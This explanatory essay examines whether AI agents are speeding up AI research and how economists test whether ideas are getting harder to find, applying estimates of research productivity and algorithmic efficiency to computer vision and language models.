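The remaining work includes choosing ideas and testing them. In OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' work, research code was the largest category in January 2026, and technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably by August. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

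Faster coding can therefore move the delay to another part of the process. Suppose a group has enough chips to test ten ideas a week. If agents raise the number of ideas coded and ready to test each week from eight to forty, the number tested rises only from eight to ten, and the other thirty wait. Researchers then spend more of their time choosing which ideas to test, and choosing well matters more than before. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks ease. It warns that the overall pace of progress will probably not keep up with its measures of code and experiments.

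METR's August 2026 note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, looks directly for faster discovery on problems where the aim is to find the best possible solution and a computer can score each attempt. Language models suit such problems well because they can propose thousands of solutions and keep the best. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple model had beaten the best known results on all five problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR expected this technology to speed up overall progress significantly but did not find that it had, and calls the result a puzzle. Some domains did accelerate more than others.

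One possible explanation is that agents are better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives examples from attempts to set speed records for training a small language model. In November 2024, borrowing a design from computer vision cut the record from 7.8 minutes to 7.2, and later records built on the change. But in three 2025 benchmarks of optimization and AI research, agents mostly achieved what the benchmarks' designers called "surface-level speedups". Those benchmarks tested older models, so they are better evidence of what early agents could do than of what agents can do in late 2026.

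*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents also performed poorly when given an open-ended research question instead of a defined target. It leaves open whether this matters for the pace of AI progress, since a company could improve its models quickly through a long series of well-defined optimizations, with people supplying the occasional new direction.

More papers would not settle the question either. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to a narrower range of topics, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites research on 41 million papers that also associates AI use with less follow-on engagement from other scientists. If many people use similar tools on the same well-documented problems, each can publish more while the field explores less.

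*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more productive AI research becomes as models improve. It measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes models' performance across benchmarks. It uses engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to calculate that each one-point rise in the index since coding agents appeared has made AI research and development about 9% more productive. In the paper's model, each point would have to raise productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power.

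The 9% figure is based on the same kind of self-report as Anthropic's estimates, and on the assumption that help with engineering indicates the effect on research as a whole. If engineers overstate their gains, or if testing and choosing ideas have sped up less than coding, the true figure is lower. Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the return has been rising lately, so an average over the period since coding agents appeared may understate their current effect.

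## How do economists test whether ideas are getting harder to find?

Economists test whether ideas are getting harder to find by comparing how fast a technology improves with how much research goes into it. The best-known test is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which starts from a relation that is true by definition:

growth rate of the technology = research effort × research productivity

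If research effort rises while the growth rate stays the same, research productivity must have fallen.

Computer chips are the main example. For about 50 years, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. With continuous compounding, that is growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. If the effort in 1971 is one unit, each unit produced growth of 35% a year in 1971 but only 35% / 18, or 1.9%, in 2014. Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) quotes the study's figure of a 7% annual decline in research productivity, which means that productivity halved about every ten years.

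Other cases look similar. According to Asterisk, a magazine that disputes the study's conclusion, yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has slowed.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in these cases by dividing research spending by a wage, rather than by counting researchers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired if it had paid for nothing else. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates this with an industry that spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Either budget would pay for 1,000 scientists, so research effort has not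 changed.

### Crowding and past progress

Research productivity can fall because ideas are harder to find, but also because researchers get in each other's way. An equation from the economist Charles Jones, one of the study's coauthors, separates the two causes:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

- A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
- (1/A)(dA/dt) is its growth rate, the rise in A over a short time as a share of A.
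- I is research effort.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- λ is the strength of the link between extra effort and growth.
- β is how strongly past progress holds back further growth.

The exponent λ measures the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling research effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because teams often duplicate each other's discoveries.

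If β is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on the technology's current level. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. β reflects the net effect of two opposing forces. Past discoveries help researchers make new ones, which is the standing-on-shoulders effect, but researchers also tend to use up the easiest ideas first. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, call the second force "fishing out". Past progress makes it easier to add a fixed amount to A when β is below 1 and harder when β is above 1.

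Suppose research effort rises by 1% and stays higher. With λ = 0.5, a growth rate of 2% a year at first becomes 2.01%. The technology slowly rises above the level it would otherwise have reached, which makes further growth harder. This continues until the fall in A^(−β) has cancelled the effect of the extra effort. By then A is r percent higher than it would have been, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, 1% more effort eventually makes the technology 2% better.

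When effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the technology's growth rate is r times the growth rate of effort. For chips, effort grew by 6.7% a year and transistor counts by 35%, so r is about 5. Returns this high are compatible with a steep fall in research productivity because transistor counts doubled more than 21 times in this period. Each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before, but this compounds to an 18-fold increase in effort.

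The US economy looks much worse by this measure. Ekerdt and Wu note that Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide productivity figures imply a β of about 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes r about 0.3. With β at 3.1, doubling the economy's productivity would cut the growth from a given amount of research by more than seven-eighths.

Steady growth rates are enough to estimate r, but not λ and β separately. If λ is 1 for chips, past progress explains the whole 18-fold fall in research productivity. If λ is 0.5, crowding explains a factor of √18, or about 4.2, and past progress explains the remaining factor of 4.2, so ideas getting harder to find would account for only part of the fall. Later estimates, including those for machine learning, therefore often focus on r.

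### Percentages or absolute gains?

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and the conclusion can depend on that choice. In Clancy's simplified example, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year. That was 1.5% annual growth when the yield was 100 bushels, but only 1% when it reached 150. Research output was therefore steady in bushels but fell by a third in percentage terms. In the Jones equation, this is the case where β is 1.

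A blog post on an early version of the study, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. The post counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. It sees nothing surprising in needing 25 times as many researchers to go from 32 million to 64 million as it once took to go from one to two. (The published study's figure is 18, not 25.)

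The table compares the two ways of measuring progress. The last column follows from the growth rates already given.

| Case | Research effort | Percentage growth per unit of effort | Absolute gain per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18 times as much | Fell 18-fold | Rose more than 100,000-fold |
| US corn, 1980–2008 (Clancy's example) | About the same | Fell by a third | About the same |
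| Major US crops, 1969–2009 | 6 to 24 times as much | Fell 6-fold to 24-fold | Fell 3-fold to 13-fold |

With steady growth, absolute gains per unit of effort rise whenever the technology grows faster than research effort, that is, when r is above 1. The choice of unit therefore reverses the conclusion for chips but not for the crops in the last row. It doesn't change the conclusion for drug research either. Conversable Economist quotes the study's finding that the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States shows little or no trend, although research effort rose ninefold. Each unit of effort therefore led to far fewer new drugs.

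The case for percentages comes from growth theory. Clancy explains that in standard models, income per person grows by a constant percentage only if technology does too. Percentages are therefore useful for testing whether a fixed amount of research can keep an economy growing at its usual rate. They are less useful for testing whether any one idea has become harder to find, because ideas have no natural unit. Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* that the test assumes a unit by defining a constant flow of ideas as whatever produces constant percentage growth.

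### What counts as research effort?

The two crop examples also measure research effort differently. Clancy's counts all US agricultural research, which stayed roughly constant, while Bloom and colleagues count only research directed at the yields of particular crops, which grew many times over. The narrow measure leaves out research that helps yields indirectly, and it can count money shifted from another goal as new effort. The broad measure includes research that was never meant to raise yields.

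For health, Bloom and colleagues measure output as years of life saved and effort as the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. Papers are therefore an input here, though earlier comparisons treated them as a researcher's output. If medical researchers split the same work into more articles, measured research productivity would fall even though they discovered just as much. Clancy reports that papers per author, across science as a whole, were very stable in the twentieth century and have risen slightly since, even though measured research productivity fell.

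Timing is another difficulty. In the abstract of *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey criticize Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's growth by that year's number of researchers. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that affects growth over many years and gradually loses its value. Suppose research takes ten years to affect growth, and a field doubles its staff after a long period at a constant size. Five years later, the test would show that research productivity had halved, although the new researchers' work could not have had any effect yet.

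The delay between research and its results matters less when effort has grown at a steady rate for decades. If effort grows by 7% a year and affects growth ten years later, the number of researchers responsible for this year's growth is always about half of today's number. Using the wrong year's effort therefore gives the wrong level of research productivity but the right trend. The objection is more serious for a field that has recently expanded than for chips.

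### Are researchers less able on average?

Ekerdt and Wu argue that part of the fall in research productivity comes from a change in who does research. The number of US researchers grew about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labor force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, the new researchers would have had to be less able. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49%.

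If the number of researchers rose sixfold but their average ability halved, total research effort would only have about tripled. With steady growth, research productivity would then have fallen by two-thirds instead of five-sixths, a large correction that still leaves most of the fall.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate ability from earnings. Researchers who left for other kinds of work earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able researchers than average. Earnings among researchers and other college graduates also became more unequal as more people went to college. Ekerdt and Wu interpret this as a sign that colleges were admitting people with a wider range of ability. But earnings could also have spread out because employers began to pay more for particular skills, in which case the model would overstate the fall in researchers'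 average ability.

Ekerdt and Wu show that dividing research spending by the average wage does not correct for a decline in researchers' ability, because the average wage falls with it. Suppose an industry employs 100 researchers who each have one unit of ability and earn $100,000, for a total of $10 million. Later it employs 600 researchers who each have half a unit and earn $50,000, for a total of $30 million. Dividing the later total by the average wage gives 600, the headcount. Dividing it by the price of a full unit of ability, still $100,000, gives the correct figure of 300 units of ability. Nobody can observe that price without first knowing how able the researchers are. Bloom and colleagues use the average wage of college-educated men, which has the same problem if the average ability of graduates fell as colleges expanded.

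In an appendix to the same paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) add evidence from test scores and patents. Scientists and engineers in a US survey that began in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude test scores than those in a survey that began in 1979. Other workers' scores did not change in this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that differences in experience could explain some of this gap, because the data cannot fully separate the effects of an inventor's starting date, experience, and the passage of time.

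Average researcher ability stops falling once the share of the workforce in research levels off, whereas crowding (the stepping-on-toes effect) continues as long as the number of researchers grows. For this reason, Ekerdt and Wu expect long-run economic growth to be 1.85 times as high as a model that ignores the change in ability would predict. They still conclude that both ideas and researchers are getting harder to find.

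The number of machine learning authors has grown much faster than the number of US researchers, so their average ability could have fallen further. It could also have risen, because many newcomers had already published elsewhere, and high salaries may have attracted unusually able people.

### Do growth figures measure ideas?

Another objection is that the test follows old technologies and misses new ones. Clancy summarizes a 2021 critique by Guzey and Rischel, who argue that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology. For example, breeding faster horses may get harder every year, but people can invent the car. Research productivity could therefore fall within every technology without falling overall.

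Bloom and colleagues' broader measures partly address this objection. Years of life saved include the benefits of antibiotics, chemotherapy and every later kind of treatment, yet each year saved takes more and more research. Companies can also move their research money to whatever new technology looks most profitable, but on average they need increasing research effort to raise their sales or market value by a given percentage. Clancy cites a study that found the same in China and Germany.

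These broader measures have their own weakness, because they depend on much more than research. A company's sales can rise because it enters a larger market. Bloom and colleagues' measure for the whole economy is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Guzey and Rischel say nobody should use it to measure innovation. Clancy cites research that attributes part of the slowdown in total factor productivity since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving less often between regions.

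Asterisk goes further, arguing that researchers find as many good ideas as before but markets have become worse at turning them into growth. If laboratories developed better seeds every year but farmers did not buy them, yields would stagnate, and the test would wrongly attribute the stagnation to the laboratories.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. But the growth that firms achieved after accounting for their patents declined.

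Asterisk gives figures from an earlier version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, though the data varied too much to rule out no change. Breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. But the average patent had become less valuable to stock market investors. Asterisk also cites research showing that less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones, which would slow economic growth even if every laboratory did as well as before.

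Patents measure ideas more directly than economic growth does, but the size of the advance behind each patent can also change over time. Firms may have started to patent smaller advances, or to patent more often to keep competitors away. The breakthrough measure only partly solves this problem, because when a field becomes crowded, its earlier patents have more later patents that could resemble them. Ekerdt and Wu use the same measure in their appendix and find fewer breakthroughs among newer inventors. This doesn't contradict the result for firms, because Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors while adjusting for the year of the patent, while the other result tracks firms' output per dollar over time.

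Some attempts to measure ideas in science directly also point to a slowdown. Clancy calculates that nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in the sciences before the 1970s went to discoveries published in the preceding 20 years, compared with about half today. Another study counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of phrases from paper titles. The count grew for most of the twentieth century but has fallen since 2005. Both measures cover science, while Fort and colleagues study inventions by companies, so ideas may have become harder to find in one setting and not the other.

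The argument about markets has little force for computer chips or machine learning benchmarks, because researchers can count transistors or score models without knowing how much either adds to the economy. However, counting only transistors leaves out other advances in chips. Clancy cites an essay by Kressel, who points out that much chip research aims at other goals, such as energy efficiency, and that progress across these goals remains strong.

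### Where do better tools appear in the test?

The test counts tools as research effort only to the extent that somebody pays for them. In Clancy's example, research effort equals 1,000 scientists in both 1950 and 2000. If half of each budget goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years. The other half, $10 million in 1950 and $40 million in 2000, pays for equipment and materials. The example adjusts for inflation, so each scientist in 2000 has about four times as much to work with, yet measured effort is the same. The test therefore allows for researchers becoming better equipped as the economy grows richer, and Bloom and colleagues still find that research productivity is falling.

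When economists measure research effort by spending, any benefit of a tool beyond its price counts as research productivity. A free software framework adds nothing to research spending, however much work it saves. A laboratory that spends $1 million on chips adds the same amount to its measured research effort whether the chips are fast or slow. If an analyst measures effort by counting researchers instead, the input excludes even the chip purchase, and everything the chips make possible looks like higher research productivity.

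The Jones equation has no separate term for tools either. Better tools would raise θ over time, but the equation treats θ as a constant. An analyst who fits it to the data will tend to underestimate β, because better tools offset some of the rising difficulty.

Suppose a technology grows by 20% a year both before and after research effort doubles, so research productivity halves. If tools did not improve, each unit of effort has become half as effective because of rising difficulty, crowding or less able researchers. But if better tools let each unit of effort run three times as many experiments, the average experiment now contributes a sixth as much growth as before. Growth and effort are the same in both cases, so economists need a separate measure of what the tools did to tell the cases apart.

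## What does that test show for computer vision and language benchmarks?

In both computer vision and language modeling, the number of researchers has grown very fast while the rate of progress has stayed roughly steady, so research productivity as economists define it has fallen steeply. But the main estimates of the returns to research (r) are 1 or higher, which would mean that each researcher still adds at least as much to algorithmic efficiency in absolute terms as before. The two results are compatible, and both depend heavily on who counts as a researcher.

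### The first test on machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's dissertation was the first direct test of whether ideas are getting harder to find in machine learning. It covered 93 benchmarks in computer vision, natural language processing and machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. According to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the unique authors who published on each subject, using arXiv and Web of Science, a large index of academic papers.

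Research effort in computer vision grew about tenfold, but progress on the benchmarks did not visibly speed up. The same was true in the other two areas. Besiroglu estimated that research productivity fell by between 4% and 26% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would cut the growth from a given amount of research by a third, and the higher rate would cut it by 95%. The figure for computer chips, 7% a year, is near the lower end of that range.

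The dissertation found evidence of both the stepping-on-toes effect and the standing-on-shoulders effect. *Position* gives a plausible reason for the stepping-on-toes effect. So many people now work on machine learning that separate groups study the same problems and reach similar conclusions, even in specialized subfields. This duplication does little harm when a method works, because somebody publishes it, but other groups may never hear about a method that failed and may spend money and computing power trying it again.

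Counting authors probably exaggerates the growth in effort, because many newcomers contribute only a small part of one paper. But even if each newcomer did half as much research as an original author, a tenfold rise in authors would raise effort 5.5-fold, and research productivity would still fall by 82%, instead of 90%.

Benchmark scores also have a ceiling. If 3% of the labels in an image test are wrong, even a perfect model will score about 97%. Scores have to improve more slowly as they approach that ceiling, however good the new ideas are. Besiroglu checked for scores near their ceiling and still concluded that research productivity had declined.

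### Measuring efficiency instead of scores

Later studies mostly avoid the ceiling by measuring how much computing power a newer method needs to reach an older score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom, as its target. By 2019, training a model to that accuracy took 44 times less computing power, which means algorithmic efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become only 11 times as efficient over the same period.

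This kind of estimate depends strongly on the target chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a difficult one. An early model can reach an easy target with a little more computing power, so later methods seem to save little. It might need enormously more to reach a difficult one, so almost any later method that reaches it looks like a huge advance.

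Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one statistical model to the accuracy of many ImageNet systems, rather than choosing a single target. The model used each system's computing power, amount of training data and year of publication. If a system from 2017 is as accurate as one from 2016 that used more computing power and the same data, the difference in computing power indicates how much a year of better methods replaced. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing power needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. The 95% confidence interval was 4 to 25 months. Efficiency would grow eightfold each year at the short end of that range and 40% at the long end.

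The study compared systems using the results their inventors first reported. It left out later re-implementations of old models, partly because newer software libraries might have improved their results.

### Returns to research in computer vision

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared this rate of progress with growth in the number of researchers. They counted the unique authors in OpenAlex whose papers were about both computer vision and deep learning. They divided the growth rate of efficiency between 2012 and 2022 by the growth rate of the number of authors and got an r of 1.45. Fitting a version of the Jones equation that includes random variation gave a median r of 1.44, with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42. Taken literally, the median means that 1% more authors would eventually make vision algorithms about 1.4% more efficient.

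The close agreement between 1.45 and 1.44 is weaker evidence than it looks. The fit used only one observation of progress, the total gain over the decade, which is too little to determine several unknown quantities. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian statistics, which start from a "prior", a statement of how plausible each value is before seeing the data. Their prior for r was very broad, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, but they also chose it so that efficiency and the number of authors would typically both grow at steady rates. When both grow steadily, r equals the simple ratio, so the fit was likely to give a similar answer.

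The fit also cannot separate crowding from rising difficulty. The 90% interval was 0.29 to 6.0 for λ, which reflects crowding, and 0.22 to 4.1 for β, which reflects how much past progress makes further progress harder. The range for λ is wide enough to include both severe crowding and none.

### Warnings from chess and the US economy

The same study had much better data on Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day to measure research effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio was 2.4. Fitting the Jones equation to 255 observations of progress gave an r of only 0.825.

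The simple ratio is accurate when effort and efficiency have both settled into steady growth. If a team stays the same size but keeps improving its program, growth in effort is zero and the ratio is infinite, even though adding a team member would not bring infinite progress. When effort grows slowly, the ratio still overstates the effect of extra effort, though less severely, because it includes progress that the existing effort would have produced anyway.

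If computer vision had an error as large as the one in chess, its true r would be about 0.5. The error is probably smaller, because the number of vision authors grew much faster than the number of chess tests, so the people there at the start accounted for less of the progress. The chess data also include a sudden jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Such jumps make any growth rate less reliable.

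Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed Bloom and colleagues' figures for US total factor productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent years for estimating λ and β separately. They could not even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Research may well drive productivity, but showing that it does requires other evidence.

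For chess, the link between tests and progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Computer vision has only one observation, so nobody can run the same check, and the estimate of 1.44 assumes that additional authors cause progress. Progress surely also attracts authors, since exciting results bring students and money into a field. Erdil and colleagues raised this problem for chess and found no good way to correct for it. It could be worse in computer vision, where the rush of new authors followed AlexNet's success.

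### How fast have language models become more efficient?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a similar method on over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests came from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Both measure a model's loss, in this case how badly it predicts the next word. The equation they fitted has roughly this form:

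loss = a / (N · e^(mt))^p + b / (D · e^(nt))^q

- N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the amount of text used to train it.
- t is the number of years since a fixed date.
- m is the yearly rate at which better methods make each parameter more useful, and n is the same rate for each piece of text.
- a, b, p and q are constants estimated from the data.

In this equation, a model from a later year behaves like an older model with more parameters and more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate m + n. Ho and colleagues' median estimate was that efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year that later papers usually round to three. Their 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

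These figures cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models' results on different benchmarks onto one scale of capability, and estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability fell 6-fold each year. The estimate ranged from no improvement to 50-fold, depending on which family of models the analysis used to measure the effect of computing power. An estimate using only the models with the best algorithms at each date was 9-fold.

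*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, gives a higher figure. Its best guess is a 10-fold gain each year for all stages of training combined, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. It also lists other estimates, including a 2025 guess by Scher of 20-fold, mostly for pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, list an estimate of 3.5-fold for all stages.

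Experiments have given lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the most important innovations from 2012 to 2023. They could account for less than a 10-fold gain in efficiency, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had found for the same period.

Part of the gap arises because some innovations improve efficiency more in larger models. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM with a small computing budget and 26 times as efficient with a budget 30 times larger. Growth in computing power therefore accounts for part of the measured gain in algorithms. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, pretraining efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year for small models and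 2.5-fold a year for the largest. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis by Gundlach, gives about 1.6-fold a year for models with a fixed size and amount of data.

| Study | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet, all accuracies | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
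| Ho and colleagues | Language pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language pretraining, small and large models | 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold | – |
| Gundlach | Fixed model size and data | 1.6-fold | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Comparing individual models gives a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took the same amount of computing power to train. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold gain a year.

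A 10-fold yearly gain is harder to explain by changes in model design. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI acknowledges that the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain this, and suggests that better training data accounts for much of the gain. Companies have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and examples generated by other models.

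Learning from another model can also make efficiency look better than it is. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the computing power to train. But it learned from BERT, and estimates of efficiency usually leave out the computing power used to train the original model. An estimate of about 3-fold for pretraining has more support than one of 10-fold overall, although the higher estimate includes recent advances in reasoning that the older tests miss.

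### Staff growth at the leading laboratories

Author counts are a poor guide to effort at companies that publish little, so Cunningham and colleagues use staff numbers instead. They cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. A separate study found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. These figures include salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly.

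For their main calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and staff both triple every year. This gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Their measure of research effort also includes experimental compute, which they assume triples each year too. They do not need to know how companies divide their spending between people and computing power, because the average of two equal growth rates is the same whatever the weights.

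The calculation leaves out the computing power that coding agents use for research, because companies publish too little about it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If computing power for agents became a substantial part of spending, research effort would be growing faster than the calculation assumes, and r would be lower for the same rate of progress.

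The dates also do not match, since the efficiency estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and the staff figures begin in 2022. For most of the earlier period, the best evidence of effort is the number of authors in arXiv's AI categories, which grew by about a third a year. Comparing efficiency growth with growth in that number would give an r of about 3.7. Erdil and colleagues warn that the choice of whom to count matters most in a new field, where a narrow count, such as the staff of a few companies, starts from a small base and can grow much faster than a broad one.

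### How r can be 1 while research productivity collapses

Suppose a laboratory starts with 100 researchers, and its staff and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. Efficiency then grows at a continuously compounded rate of ln 3, or about 110%, per year.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
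| Growth rate of efficiency | 110% | 110% | 110% | 110% |
| Growth rate per 100 researchers | 110% | 37% | 12% | 4% |
| Gain over the next year, per 100 researchers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, falls by two-thirds every year, but the absolute gain per researcher stays the same. In the first year, 100 people raise efficiency from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. In the third year, 900 people raise it from 9 to 27, a gain of 18, which is again 2 for every 100 people.

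Research productivity falls by two-thirds a year solely because the number of researchers triples each year. If efficiency rose 10-fold every year instead of 3-fold, research productivity would start higher but still fall by two-thirds a year, because the same growth rate would be divided among three times as many people each year. In a steadily improving field, the rate of decline shows how fast the field is adding researchers, while r compares that growth in effort with the resulting growth in efficiency.

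The decline still matters in practice. If λ and β are both 1 and the laboratory stops hiring when it reaches 2,700 researchers, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year. It therefore grows 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Growth would slow and fall short of a forecast that efficiency triples every year, even though each researcher contributes as much as ever.

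The same calculation applies to vision, where efficiency that doubles every nine months grows by ln 2 / 0.75 = 0.92 log points a year (a log point is one unit of the natural logarithm). A ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew by 0.92 / 1.45 = 0.64 log points a year, or about 90%. Each year, research productivity fell by 47% and efficiency per author rose by a third.

The number of computer vision researchers did not grow by 90% a year, which would be an almost 600-fold increase in a decade. Few people were writing about deep learning in 2012, so an established vision researcher who switched to neural networks in 2015 appears in this count as a new researcher. If the input is instead authors in all of arXiv's AI categories, effort grew by about a third a year, research productivity fell by about 26% a year, and r is about 3.1. That count is too broad for computer vision, but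 it shows how much the answer depends on which authors are counted.

The next table applies the simple ratio to several of the estimates for language models.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if staff double each year | r if staff triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Yearly fall in research productivity | 50% | 67% |

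Research productivity falls steeply in every combination, provided that progress has not sped up. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) support that condition, finding that many machine learning benchmarks improved at roughly constant exponential rates over long periods. The value of r is much less certain. Each researcher's absolute contribution shrinks over time at the lowest rate of progress and grows quickly at the highest.

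### Were the benchmark gains real progress?

All these estimates assume that a better score reflects a better method. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve, because a question that every model answers correctly cannot show which model is better. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), models exceeded human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within 18 months of its release. Researchers had built SuperGLUE to replace an easier set, GLUE.

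*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) collected 3,765 vision and language benchmarks with at least one reported result. It identified three typical patterns of progress. In one, which 378 benchmarks fitted, scores had stopped improving or were close to their limit. Some of these benchmarks may have stalled because researchers lost interest, so a stall alone doesn't show that the task had become harder.

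A test based on benchmark scores can be distorted when researchers move to new tasks. Suppose the number of vision authors doubles, but half of them move from an old benchmark to a new task. The old benchmark has as many people working on it as before, and its scores improve at the same rate. An analyst who divides that progress by all vision authors will find that research productivity has halved. Combining many benchmarks on one scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does, reduces this problem because new benchmarks can replace exhausted ones.

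Unequal tuning causes the opposite error, making new methods look better than they are. Suppose two methods are equally good, and that changing a method's settings moves its score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Researchers try 50 settings for their own method and 5 for the older one, then report the best result for each. On average, the reported score for their method will be about half a point higher.

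Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found such problems in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that it can, for example, find other photographs of the same bird species. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. When Musgrave and coauthors tested old and new methods under equal conditions, they found the improvements were marginal at best.

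Large models make such checks difficult. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (2024) argues that the most successful models take too much time and money to replicate, so papers report noisy results from too few runs. It concludes that each new table of scores makes such tables less trustworthy.

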